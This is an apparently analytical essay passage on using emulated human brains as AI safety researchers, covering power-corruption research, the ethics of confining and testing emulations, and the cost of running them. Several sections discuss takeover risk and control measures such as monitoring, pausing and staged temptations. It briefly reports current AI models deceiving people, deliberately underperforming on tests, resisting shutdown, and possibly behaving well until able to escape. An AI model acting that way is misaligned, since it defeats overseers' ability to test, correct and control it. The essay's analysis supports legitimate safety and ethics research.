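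Failures like these mainly show that recalling power, or standing like a powerful person, doesn't do much. Experiments that give people real control over money are more relevant. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues reported two in 2015. Volunteers acting as leaders divided real payments between themselves and their followers, and could earn more by shrinking the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders abused their position more when they had more followers or more options. The second, with 240 people, tracked leaders over several rounds. Those who had scored higher on honesty beforehand behaved better at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of having more power.

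That last result counts against solving the problem by scanning an honest person, but another study is more hopeful. In 2012 Katherine DeCelles and colleagues let students take up to ten points each from a shared pool that would run out if they took too many. Those who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points on average. Among those who had written about having power, students who cared little about being a moral person took about 7.5, and students who cared a lot took about 5.5. Power seemed to strengthen the tendencies students already had. But this study also relied on remembered power, and it was small, so it would need repeating before a project could use it to choose whom to scan.

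Evidence from outside the laboratory involves higher stakes. In a 2014 paper, Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig used candidates' mandatory wealth declarations to compare Indian politicians who won elections with the runners-up. Winners' assets grew 3% to 5% a year faster, mostly because of those who became ministers. Comparing winners with runners-up, especially after close elections, makes it less likely that the gap arose because winners were a different sort of person. However, some of the extra wealth may have been legal, and all the politicians had chosen to seek office.

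Together, these studies suggest that real, poorly supervised power makes the average person somewhat more selfish, but not that it reliably turns decent people into tyrants. However, none of them offered anyone more than money or an ordinary political office, and a modest change in the average can hide a large change in a few people. If one emulation in a hundred would respond badly to great power, a study of 240 volunteers could easily miss the problem.

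### Emulations would not agree with one another

*3. Uploading* objects most bluntly to relying on human motivations, because having human desires is very different from wanting other people's desires to be met. We call it love when people do want this, but they usually don't, which is why we have locks and courts. By the essay's standard, an aligned agent would want nothing for itself and would care about survival only to keep helping, which even devoted parents don't manage.

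Emulations would therefore compete with one another as well as with the rest of us. In the essay's example, someone uploads early and raises her IQ to 1,000, but somebody with Stalin's morals has already reached 10,000. The essay concludes that we need aligned superintelligence to make uploading safe, rather than the other way round, and proposes a legal system run by an AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest emulation.

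That proposal doesn't help a safety project, because people who already had a superintelligence they could trust to run the courts wouldn't need emulated researchers to help them build one. The standard of selflessness is also higher than the job requires. A researcher who wants credit, money and a nice simulated house can still find real errors in a safety argument, and living researchers with similar motives regularly do. The objection is much stronger against enhanced emulations who are free to race one another, which is the case the essay is mostly about.

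Yudkowsky has long argued that if a superintelligence optimises the world for values that are even slightly wrong, the result will be worthless. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks how much humans' values differ from one another, and whether they too would diverge under such strong optimisation. If values have to be exactly right, another person's emulation may be nearly as bad a ruler as an AI. But if roughly right values are enough, an AI trained on human culture might have them too.

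Someone who favours emulation can answer that people are much more like one another than AIs are like people, and Carlsmith accepts that this is a real difference. Perhaps people are similar enough to agree on most things after enough reflection. That is a reasonable hope, but it depends on facts about human values that nobody has established. Whether people would agree matters most if somebody plans to put an emulation in charge of everything. The differences between two decent people matter much less for research that other people can check and stop.

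Disagreement among emulations can also help. An emulation who wants to seize power has to worry that others won't go along with her. And one who disagrees with a colleague's reasoning is more likely to look for mistakes in it.

### Are trained motivations any better?

Carlsmith thinks an AI's motivations may be easier to get right than an emulation's, because people put deliberate effort into shaping the AI's. Humans did not evolve to be safe to copy, and parents have to work with whatever children they get.

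AI developers can therefore aim for traits that few people have, such as not minding being switched off. They can put an AI through millions of staged temptations, change its training and start again. Operators could do some of this with copies of an emulation, but they would be putting someone who feels fear through repeated crises. Testing current AIs doesn't raise that ethical problem, at least if they feel nothing.

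In his December talk, Carlsmith said it was plausibly not that hard to build an AI that behaves more ethically in everyday situations than many average people. He distinguished this from building an AI that we could trust with unlimited power, and from building one that we would trust with such power more than we would trust any human. The last comparison is the fair one to make with an emulation, and it is not obvious that the emulation would be more trustworthy than the AI.

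However, AIs still fail to meet much easier standards. In his essay on human-like motivations, Carlsmith accepts that current models are sometimes willing to deceive people, deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities, and resist being shut down. He adds that they mostly do so for reasons people can follow, such as finishing a task. Even so, an employer would dismiss someone for less. Developers can test AIs freely, which helps them find such behaviour, but they can only catch what an AI does during a test.

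An AI that wants to escape control may behave well until it gets a chance. This risk is one of the main reasons people turn to emulation, but emulations could deceive us in the same way. People are very good at behaving well while on probation, and an emulated safety researcher would understand what her examiners were looking for.

The remaining advantage of emulation is that people are more predictable to other people. Carlsmith accepts that the stranger an AI's motivations are, the harder it is to predict how they will apply in new situations. If a shy, honest colleague suddenly had to run a country, her friends could make sensible guesses about what might go wrong, such as that she would avoid confrontation or rely too much on one adviser. Nobody can yet make guesses that good about an AI from its behaviour in tests. This advantage shrinks the more an emulation's situation differs from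 anything the person's friends have seen.

### Whom should a project scan?

Eth proposes scanning unusually intelligent and ethical people from diverse cultures. He hopes that a well-coordinated group of them would begin to approximate what Yudkowsky calls humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what we would all want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were. He expects the early emulations to be more ethical than average, because uploading someone much more ethical than oneself would have more support than uploading someone much less ethical, and the public would argue a lot about who should go first. He admits that unethical people may pay for their own scans, and that a competitive market would probably favour profitable emulations instead.

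Ethical people are hard to select, even though employers have used written integrity tests for decades. A 2012 meta-analysis by Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a correlation of about .32 between test scores and misconduct at work. The correlation was .42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but only .15 when the researchers used company records. A psychiatric interview might exclude people with obvious disorders, but it is unlikely to identify which of several pleasant, successful scientists would misuse great power.

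The threshold example suggests that a candidate's record is most informative where she could have misbehaved without consequences, or where she gave up power she had. She might have handed over an organisation she founded, published evidence that disproved her own best-known theory, or accepted an outside ruling against her when she had enough support to ignore it. A candidate who has never had power may be just as good, but her record provides less evidence. Projects should also be wary of anyone who is very keen to be chosen, even though they can only scan people who consent.

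Operators can also get to know the emulation once it is running. In an example from his talk, Carlsmith would spend time with an emulation before giving it a high-stakes job, and he wouldn't give it an intelligence-enhancing drug just as it started. That way its psychology stays the same while its responsibilities grow. Increasing those responsibilities in small steps would also help, although nobody can rehearse the final step to having real power.

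Emulating several people is safer than copying one, because copies of the same person would tend to give in to the same temptation. Suppose a dangerous action needs the agreement of five emulations, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing when she shouldn't. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But all five, whatever culture they came from, might come to believe that the operators treat emulated people badly. If there is a 5% chance of something that would make every emulation agree, the overall risk is at least 5%, however many more the project adds. Some of the people who have to agree should therefore be biological, with different interests from the emulations.

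Outside institutions could make an emulation's character matter less by keeping the chance of a successful takeover low. They might control her hardware and network access, pay outsiders to check her results, and give the power to pause her to people who don't profit from her work. Similar institutions already cope with brilliant, ambitious and occasionally dishonest researchers, and could probably handle a few dozen emulations running near human speed. They would struggle with a hundred thousand running fifty times faster, since a committee that takes a week to decide would give them almost a subjective year to prepare.

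The institutions would also have to watch the people who own the project. A founder who chooses himself as the original, or picks an original mainly for her loyalty to him, could gain thousands of tireless workers who share his aims. Perfect copying would make that easier. The founder should therefore not decide alone whom to scan, and nobody with a say in the decision should be a candidate.

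## May emulated people be set to this work?

Most of the precautions that make an emulation safer to employ would be serious wrongs if used on a living researcher. The emulation's operators would confine her to their own machines, monitor her thoughts, stage temptations without telling her, and pause her whenever a test result worried them. They want an emulation because she has a person's judgement, conscience and attachments, and that likeness is also the best reason to think they owe her what they would owe a person.

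### Would she feel anything?

Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. An accurate emulation reproduces that organisation, so on this view the emulated person would be conscious much as the original was. The philosopher David Chalmers supports functionalism with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, and she still says that sunsets look red. If chips can't support experience, hers must either vanish at a single replacement, which would make one neuron absurdly important, or fade slowly while she sincerely insists that nothing has changed. Chalmers thinks it more plausible that her experience stays the same.

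Biological theorists answer that consciousness needs a living brain, and they compare an emulation to a simulated storm, which makes nothing wet. According to *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with its target, while a duplicate also shares the relevant measurable properties and causal processes. The chips in Chalmers's example physically pass signals to their neighbours, whereas an ordinary emulation is a processor updating a long list of numbers. Functionalists can reply that the memory holding those numbers is physical too, and that its states affect one another in the same pattern as the brain's. They can add that thinking may be more like arithmetic than like weather, since a simulated calculation is still a calculation, but nobody has shown which comparison is right.

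Other theories make the answer depend on the hardware. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) mentions integrated information theory and electromagnetic field theories, which arguably allow conscious AI only on unconventional computers. If one of these is true, moving an emulation from ordinary processors to brain-like chips could make her conscious without changing her behaviour. Asking her whether she is conscious wouldn't help, because an accurate copy of someone who talks about her feelings will talk about them too, whether or not it is conscious.

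Researchers can assess whether an emulation is safe without first settling whether she is conscious. An emulation with no conscious experience could still have motivations in the sense that matters for safety, so she would keep a secret, refuse a bribe or lose patience as her original would. An emulation could also suffer terribly even if bad copying had removed all her original's scruples. Evidence that an emulation is safe is therefore not evidence that she feels anything, or vice versa.

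Operators would have to decide how to treat her without knowing whether she is conscious. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give at least a 50% probability that an emulation like the one they describe is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable to give less than 1% to its having interests comparable to an ordinary human's. At 1%, mistreating a thousand fast copies through their ten thousand researcher-years of work would be as bad, in expectation, as mistreating humans for 100 person-years. Bradley and Saad answer people who distrust such calculations when the probability is small by pointing out that we don't let airlines impose anything like a 1% risk of serious harm on their passengers.

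### Is she the person who volunteered?

Chalmers's *Uploading* (2014) gives an argument on each side of whether an emulation is the same person as the volunteer who was scanned. The pessimistic argument, that it is not, starts with a scan that leaves the volunteer unharmed. She goes home while the emulation wakes up in a computer, and it seems obvious that the woman who went home is the volunteer. If the scan had killed her, the emulation would have been exactly the same, and it is hard to see how her death could turn the emulation into her.

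In the optimistic argument, surgeons replace 1% of her brain each month with an electronic equivalent. She seems to survive each month, so she presumably survives all hundred. The surgeons could then make the same replacements in a day, or in a minute, and there is no obvious speed at which she would stop surviving. Chalmers is confident that she would survive the gradual procedure but much less sure about a sudden one. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that gradual and sudden procedures don't differ in this way, and that anyone who accepts gradual replacement should also accept scanning and copying.

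The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that survival in the strict sense isn't what we should care about. He argued that if a person divided into two, neither would be her, but her relation to each would contain what matters in ordinary survival. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) thinks Parfit may be right but warns that science could turn up a relevant fact. For example, before genetics, one could reasonably have said in some cases that a child's father was whoever acted as the father, but DNA then supplied a further fact that many people care about.

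Whether an emulation is the volunteer affects who has agreed to do the work, but not whether the emulation is safe, since a stranger with the volunteer's conscience would be just as safe. A thousand copies become a thousand different people once they have separate lives. On the ordinary understanding of identity, at most one of them can be the volunteer, so at least 999 never agreed to the work. Asking the copies whether they are the volunteer won't settle the question. As one respondent pointed out in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains, a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would still be enthusiastic.

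### Emma

Bradley and Saad argue that making an AI safe conflicts with treating it ethically if the AI has interests of its own. The usual safety methods include confining a system, watching it, deceiving it during tests and changing its goals, and each of these can wrong a person. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems, and that developers should wait until someone resolves the conflict, which they don't claim is impossible.

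Their main example is Emma, an emulation created in 2080 by a company called OpenMind, which scans thousands of volunteers and sets many of Emma's parameters to the volunteers' average. At first she is too incoherent to have beliefs. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, she seems to be in a state like dreaming or psychosis, and she plausibly has emotions. After another million years or so of adjustments, she can think clearly, and the safety tests begin.

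Engineers let an emulated woman believe that she has escaped and give her fake chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her and test her again. They make her anxious or afraid whenever she has unwelcome thoughts, and stage betrayals and bereavements to see whether her values hold. For office work, they start her up believing she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. In the last stage of testing alone, her copies live through about ten billion subjective years.

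Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this story: wrongful creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting of her abilities, and exclusion from politics. They add that there may be others, because a mind that develops so strangely might suffer in ways we can't imagine.

Safety writers hope for a different kind of emulation from Emma. Engineers trained her goals into her, so under Carlsmith's rule she is AI labour. A faithful copy of a volunteer would start with a working mind and the volunteer's values, so nobody would have to spend millions of years shaping them. This would make most of the brainwashing and much of the suffering unnecessary.

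Other wrongs would remain, because operators can't assume that a copy is faithful and would still want to confine her, watch her and test her with staged temptations. Paying her wouldn't necessarily make the arrangement fair, because she couldn't look for a better job, just as a prisoner who earns wages can't. Political rights are difficult even for operators who mean well. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses how mass-produced minds could together have enormous claims to resources and influence. If every copy had a vote, whoever owned the most computers could run enough copies to win elections.

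Bradley and Saad consider avoiding the problem by creating a mind that loves its work. They borrow an example from Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza: Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose designers gave it a deep desire to dive into the Sun and send back data. It knows this and is delighted. *Digital Minds*, a research agenda, reports the view that even such willing servitude might be a kind of moral tragedy. Bradley and Saad object that Emma could not have such values from the start, and that she should be free to reconsider whatever values she has. A project that wants a faithful copy has another reason not to edit her to love her job, because it could then no longer rely on her original's record as evidence about her.

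### When the copying fails

The first attempts to emulate a human will probably go wrong, and the flawed emulations may be people too. In the earlier example of ten scanned volunteers, three emulations lost their human motivations. They would count as AI labour, but they might still be frightened or in pain.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for animals, under which researchers should assume that an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as a real one and treat it accordingly. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his example that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is the impulse to pinch an emulated mouse's simulated tail. Applied to human emulations, the principle implies that operators may not switch off an emulation with a severe mental illness if doctors may not withdraw care from a person with the same illness.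 BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes Sandberg's concern that a project could end up with many emulated "patients" who need significant resources and have no realistic chance of a cure.

Operators can pause a damaged emulation until somebody finds a treatment, which hospitals can't do with a patient, and storing her costs far less than running her. If she is in torment, they should surely stop the program at once. The person who was scanned could also leave instructions, such as not to wake a damaged copy until a repair has worked in animals. But a pause that never ends is very much like death, and a company that goes bankrupt might stop storing its damaged emulations.

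Operators might not recognise the suffering. They could look for patterns of activity that accompany pain in living people, but Bradley and Saad point out that an early emulation may be in states no human brain has ever been in. They add that a company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering rather than the suffering itself. The company also couldn't make amends to emulations that suffered by giving later ones wonderful lives, because the benefits would go to different people.

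Emulating animals first would reduce the number of failed human emulations, but it would harm animals. In a talk reported by Gizmodo, Sandberg said that virtual laboratory animals will have to be accurate before they can replace real ones, and that making them accurate will probably require experiments on real animals.

### What can the original agree to?

A volunteer can consent to having her own brain scanned, but it is much less clear whether she can consent to the work her emulation will do, because the emulation may be a different person.

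If the emulation is the same person as the volunteer, her consent is like any earlier promise, and we don't hold people to every promise. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research on people, lets participants withdraw at any time, and courts in England and the United States generally won't order someone to keep working in a job she agreed to do. If the emulation is a new person, the volunteer is more like a mother who signs her daughter up for a career. Either way, the emulation should be able to refuse for herself, so a project can write its rules without first settling whether she and the volunteer are the same person.

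The original's agreement still helps predict whether her emulation will agree. A fresh copy has all the original's reasons for volunteering, so she will probably agree too, as long as the original imagined the right situation. If the scan is harmless, the volunteer may expect to go home afterwards, but an emulation with the same expectation will wake up in a data centre. The volunteer should therefore decide as if she were certain to be the one who wakes up there. Her consent also becomes a worse guide as the emulation changes, and after five subjective years of work it is weak evidence of what the emulation would accept.

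Bradley and Saad object that Emma would have to consent to the process that shapes her before she had a mind able to consent to anything. A faithful copy largely avoids this problem, because the original was a competent adult whose consent nobody had engineered. They also object that consent has to be informed, which seems impossible if testers must deceive her. That standard is too strict, because people can agree to deception in general terms. Volunteers in drug trials accept that they may get a placebo, and an emulation could accept that some of her chances to break the rules will be staged. She would then often be unsure whether a chance was real, which Bradley and Saad themselves describe as a safeguard. But this general consent shouldn't cover a faked death in her family.

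In Hanson's emulation economy, employers typically ask an emulation before copying her, and she can ask about the new copy's job, location and friends. Her answer is much better evidence of consent than a form her original signed years earlier. But operators could also abuse fresh copies here. If each copy has a 10% chance of agreeing to a dangerous assignment, and operators ask 22 of them in slightly different ways, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will agree. They could then copy that one and claim that every worker had consented. A project should therefore publish refusals too, and probably treat a high refusal rate as a refusal by all the copies.

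Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think that AIs able to give informed consent shouldn't work without it, but that consent alone won't protect them, because one unusually compliant individual could be copied into a huge exploited underclass. More generally, they say that human norms won't always suit digital minds. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticizes their list as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if they were adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world that its concepts no longer fit. One of the two replied that the list was the working outline of a book they had abandoned.

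The complaint has less force for emulations than for other AIs. A newly started emulation remembers being human, so human rights are a sensible place to start. Those rights need changing where an emulation can do something no human can, such as running as a thousand copies at once or restarting from an earlier saved state.

### If she wants to stop

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper about choosing the first person to emulate, asks whether operators may terminate an emulation who stops work because she no longer sees its value. If she has anything like a person's moral status, they may not, just as an employer may stop paying a worker who resigns but may not kill her.

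Emulated people need a retirement when their work ends, and running them through it is expensive. Suppose each copy works for ten subjective years and then gets forty subjective years of retirement. If computing costs rise in proportion to subjective time, the project will spend four times as much on retirement as on the work. It could pause retired emulations, if they agreed, until hardware became cheaper. Most estimates of the cost of emulated labour leave out retirement, which is partly why it looks so cheap.

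She might also want to move to another operator. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that competing institutions would protect emulations better than a single central one. That seems right for ordinary jobs, where an emulation could leave a cruel employer. Leaving is harder to allow in safety work, because a researcher who can leave with what she knows isn't really confined. An independent advocate who could inspect her treatment and order a pause would partly substitute for the freedom to leave. Bradley and Saad discuss such a welfare officer and think one may be necessary but would be far from enough.

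### Sleep, amnesia or death?

A short pause may trouble an emulated person no more than an anaesthetic, but a long one is a much greater loss. If she were stored on a disk for ten years, her brain would be undamaged, but her mother might have died in the meantime.

Operators might limit drift by restoring an emulation to a saved state. For the emulation, this would partly resemble amnesia. Sedated patients often can't remember a minor operation, and nobody mourns the person who was awake for it. Losing a year is different, because the emulation might have made a close friend or forgiven her father in that time. An amnesiac's brain has also lived through the forgotten period and usually keeps some trace of it, while a restored emulation keeps none. It may be more accurate to say that one woman has ended and a younger version of her has taken her place.

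*Practitioner forecasts* reports that some writers think personal identity consists mainly in memories, and infer that deleting a branch could be permissible if the memories persist. That might justify deleting an exact duplicate, but it can't justify restoring an emulation to an old state to limit drift, because doing so discards a year's memories along with every other change.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that deleting an emulation is at worst like damaging property if other copies exist, because someone can restore the emulation from a backup. He conjectures that a biological brain may depend on quantum states that nobody can copy, so that killing a person would destroy something irreplaceable. But even on Aaronson's view, deleting a copy a month after her last backup destroys a month of memories that nobody can restore.

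In a thought experiment, Kent asks whether running the same life many times, on isolated computers, is worth more than running it once. He is drawn to the view that repetitions add less than new lives would, and he argues that tiny differences, such as one pixel of a slightly different shade, can't change the answer much. By similar reasoning, deleting a copy who split off ten seconds ago loses very little, and the loss grows as her life diverges. But Kent is comparing the value of lives that someone might create, which doesn't settle whether anyone may end a life already under way. An emulation who learns that she will be deleted in an hour may be terrified, even if another copy of her is safe.

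Keeping every copy on disk doesn't fully solve the problem. Bradley and Saad reply that making backups reduces the risk of wrongful destruction but involves more wrongful creation, and that somebody still has to decide what eventually happens to the backups.

### Would mistreatment make her dangerous?

A mistreated emulation has less to lose by rebelling. In the earlier takeover example, if bad treatment cut the value of complying from 60 to 20, the chance of success that an emulation with a conscience would need before rebelling would fall from 86% to 29%. She would probably also feel less guilty about overthrowing people who had imprisoned her. If guilt then took only 5 points off the value of a successful takeover, instead of 30, the required chance would fall to 21%.

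Coerced people can do excellent technical work. The Soviet designer Andrei Tupolev led the development of a successful bomber, the Tu-2, while he was a prisoner. But his captors could test the aeroplane. A safety project most needs emulations for judgements that are hard to check, and a resentful researcher could fail to mention a flaw she had noticed.

Treating emulations decently is a safety measure as well as a duty, because honest explanations, a fixed term and a retirement they believe in would make them more willing to comply. Some conflict would remain, since even well-treated emulations would need limits, and some would resent the limits. Operators who break a promise to one copy may also lose the trust of all the others who hear about it.

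### Volunteers in an emergency

The best argument for allowing this work is that some people would knowingly choose it. People who winter at the South Pole agree to live with a small crew for about eight months with almost no way to leave. During the COVID-19 pandemic, tens of thousands of people offered to let researchers deliberately infect them to speed up vaccine testing. If advanced AI threatened everyone alive, a researcher might gladly accept years of confinement, staged tests and an uncertain future for her copies. Her copies would have the same reasons to accept, since their own families would be among those in danger. It would be rather patronising to refuse all such volunteers for their own protection.

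Bradley and Saad are sceptical of appeals to a greater good, because people have often used them to justify atrocities against outsiders. They also point out that the excuse of a race is self-fulfilling, because if every company mistreats its emulations for fear that a worse company will win, they all keep the race going. Both objections are strong against OpenMind, which sacrifices Emma for other people's benefit, but much weaker against a woman who makes the sacrifice herself and agrees to it again after she wakes up.

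An emergency would still justify only limited terms. An emulated person should be able to refuse the work when she wakes, and again at regular intervals, without being deleted for refusing. Someone who doesn't profit from her work should decide whether the emergency is real and when it has ended, because the project's owners will always be able to claim that there is one.

A volunteer may accept the risk of waking up as a damaged copy, confused and terrified, much as patients accept risky surgery. But patients usually accept that risk because the operation might help them. A healthy volunteer accepts it for someone who may exist only because of the scan, and who may never be well enough to say whether they agree.

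## Could emulated researchers arrive in time, and at what cost?

Emulated researchers can contribute to AI safety only if somebody builds them before advanced AI has determined the outcome and a project can afford to run enough of them. Scientists are still trying to emulate the brains of worms, flies and fish, and the first human emulation is probably decades away unless AI speeds up the work.

### What scientists can map and record

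Biologists have complete wiring diagrams for a few small animals. This table follows the 2025 review by Zanichelli and colleagues, which also covers how many single neurons researchers have recorded at once.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Widest recording of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps | About half the nervous system |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
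| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Roughly the upper third of the brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About a million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About 100 neurons per probe |

The human sample came from a patient's epilepsy surgery. It makes up less than a millionth of a brain, but the images filled 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Software found about 16,000 cells in the sample. Expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected, and had finished 104 when the team released the data. At that rate, correcting every neuron in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours.

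Software is now taking over much of the work of mapping brains. International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports that the male fly map of September 2026 contains more than 300 million connections, and that its makers relied almost entirely on AI to reconstruct the brain's shape from the images.

Recording a brain's activity is harder than scanning its structure, because a dead brain can be scanned slowly but recording requires a living one. Light scatters in deep tissue, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever record every neuron in a human brain. The builders of a human emulation would therefore have to infer how its neurons behave from their structure, which has not yet worked for the whole brain of any animal.

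Two newer projects are larger but don't fill this gap. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of the mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Its makers took the biological details from general databases of cell types and connections, so it doesn't copy any particular mouse. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, along with questions about its usefulness and feasibility. Such a model would belong with the lo-fi proposals.

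### Dates and prices

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, a doctor who led the 2025 review, expects a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he thinks a mouse might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, until the 2090s at the latest.

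Schons is optimistic about wiring maps mainly because correcting them is getting cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human correction alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough. Expansion microscopy lets cheaper microscopes do the imaging, protein "barcodes" give each neuron its own colour, and a Google program called PATHFINDER cuts the human work about eightyfold. But correcting a single mouse neuron still costs about $1,000, and to map a human brain for $1 billion, each neuron would have to cost about one cent in total.

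Schons's figures are consistent only if scanning gets much cheaper. He says that, by simple extrapolation from mice, the first human wiring map would cost about $100 billion, which is more than he expects the finished emulation to cost.

The 2026 essay that compared faulty update rules to chronic drug use gives a more hopeful estimate of the cost of scanning, about $4 billion. That figure assumes 16,000 expansion microscopes running for a year, with fast optics that don't yet reach the necessary resolution. At the speed of the best current method, the same scan would take 900,000 microscope-years. The essay's figure for electron microscopes is 190,000 microscope-years, which is similar to the estimate in Zanichelli and colleagues' review of 300,000 microscope-years (30,000 microscopes running for ten years).

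Schons doubts that AI will shorten his schedule much, because many of the steps involve handling tissue and depend on one another. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, built from data pooled across many brains. A safety project would then have no original person whose record it could rely on.

### Twenty thousand chips for one person

The same 2026 essay has the most detailed estimate of what an emulation would cost to run. The figures need checking, because the author says the AI model Claude produced most of the appendices, which contain most of the calculations.

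The calculation starts from a model in Zanichelli and colleagues' review. Each neuron has five compartments that follow Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, and each synapse follows Tsodyks and Markram's. To run such a brain at human speed, a computer would need to do the following number of operations a second:

1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 8 × 10⁴ + 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 3.5 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹

Synapses account for 98% of this. A program that updated every synapse 10,000 times a second would need 400,000 to a million H100s (a chip that Nvidia makes for AI), mostly because the chips couldn't read their memory fast enough. The essay gets from there to about 20,000 chips in three steps:

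1. The program updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Most neurons fire a few times a second at most, so nearly all of the 10,000 updates would have changed nothing. This cuts the total work by a factor of 10 to 50.
2. It stores most numbers at half the usual precision, which saves both time and memory.
3. It deletes the weakest synapses. After the first two savings, the chips have enough computing power but too little memory. The synapses' state, including what they need for learning, takes up about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so that requires about 40,000 chips. Deleting synapses until about 2 petabytes remain brings the number down to 20,000, or 25,000 if one does the division exactly.

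The last step is hard to accept in an emulation meant to keep someone's motivations, because weak synapses may hold part of what the person has learned, and nobody has tested the step in a detailed brain simulation. For safety work, 40,000 chips is therefore a better starting point than 20,000, although it is the pessimistic end of the essay's range, which goes down to 10,000. Some newer chips hold 288 gigabytes, so about 12,000 of them could store 3.5 petabytes, but each costs more to rent.

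Schons also says a human simulation would need 20,000 chips, but he means one with the simplest possible neurons. He co-wrote the review the essay relies on, so his matching figure isn't independent support.

An actual simulation provides a better check. In 2024 Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University reported simulating 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. If speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, running in real time would have required 0.9 to 1.7 million chips. The chips were older than H100s and had only 16 gigabytes of memory each, so a few hundred thousand H100s might have been enough. But the model had less than a third of a human brain's synapses, and its designers had guessed the wiring from an MRI scan.

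That result is much closer to the essay's figure before the savings than after them. Lu and colleagues used different methods, so their result doesn't refute the lower figure, but it does show how much that figure depends on the first step, which engineers have benchmarked only on networks small enough to fit on one chip.

In 2020, Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to do what a human brain does. The essay's emulation needs several hundred times more, even after all the savings. Carlsmith's estimate allows for any program that can match the brain's abilities, whereas an emulation has to reproduce how the brain itself works. If he is roughly right, an AI with human abilities could be hundreds of times cheaper to run than an emulated human.

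### The price of an hour's thought

A simulation advances in steps of 100 microseconds, so to run at N times human speed, the chips have to finish each step in 100/N microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each one handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, each step must finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for sending signals between chips. At ten times human speed, each step must finish in 10 microseconds, which is too short for the updates alone. The essay's estimated ceiling is therefore about five times human speed.

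This ceiling could easily be too high. An update takes 11 microseconds only if every chip runs at its theoretical best. At half that efficiency, an update takes about 23 microseconds, and the emulation can't run much faster than four times human speed even if communication takes no time. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that a faithful model of a neuron might need hundreds of compartments. With a hundred instead of five, an emulation on 20,000 chips would run at less than half human speed.

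The estimate could also be too low. Signals between distant parts of the brain take a millisecond or more to arrive, so the chips may not need to exchange them at every step. Operators could also double the number of chips, which would roughly halve the calculation time but double the hourly bill, so an hour of the emulation's experience would cost about the same.

At $2 an hour per chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. That is $8,000 per subjective hour if the emulation runs at five times human speed, or $40,000 if it runs at human speed. The essay compares this with about $200 an hour for a living expert.

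Even $8,000 is too low, because it assumes that every hour is a working hour. An employer pays the expert for perhaps 2,000 hours a year, but a running emulation of her uses chips for all 8,760, including while she sleeps. Each working hour would therefore cost about $35,000 if she worked ordinary hours, and $16,000 if she worked twelve hours of every subjective day. Operators could avoid paying for sleep by starting a rested copy for each task and deleting it afterwards, but this raises the ethical problems discussed earlier. Giving the emulation a decent retirement would add to the cost.

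A hundred emulations would need two million chips. The essay uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, so this would be 2% of the total. Renting the two million chips for a year would cost $35 billion and, at five times human speed, give the project 500 subjective years. The same money would pay about 88,000 living experts for that year. At the start we imagined a thousand copies at ten times human speed. They would need 20 million chips, cost $350 billion a year, and probably never reach that speed.

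The comparison with living experts somewhat understates the value of emulation, because nobody can hire 88,000 good alignment researchers at any price. If one person is much better than everyone else at the problem, a copy of her might be worth far more than $200 an hour. But a project would need to be very sure of that before spending billions to emulate her.

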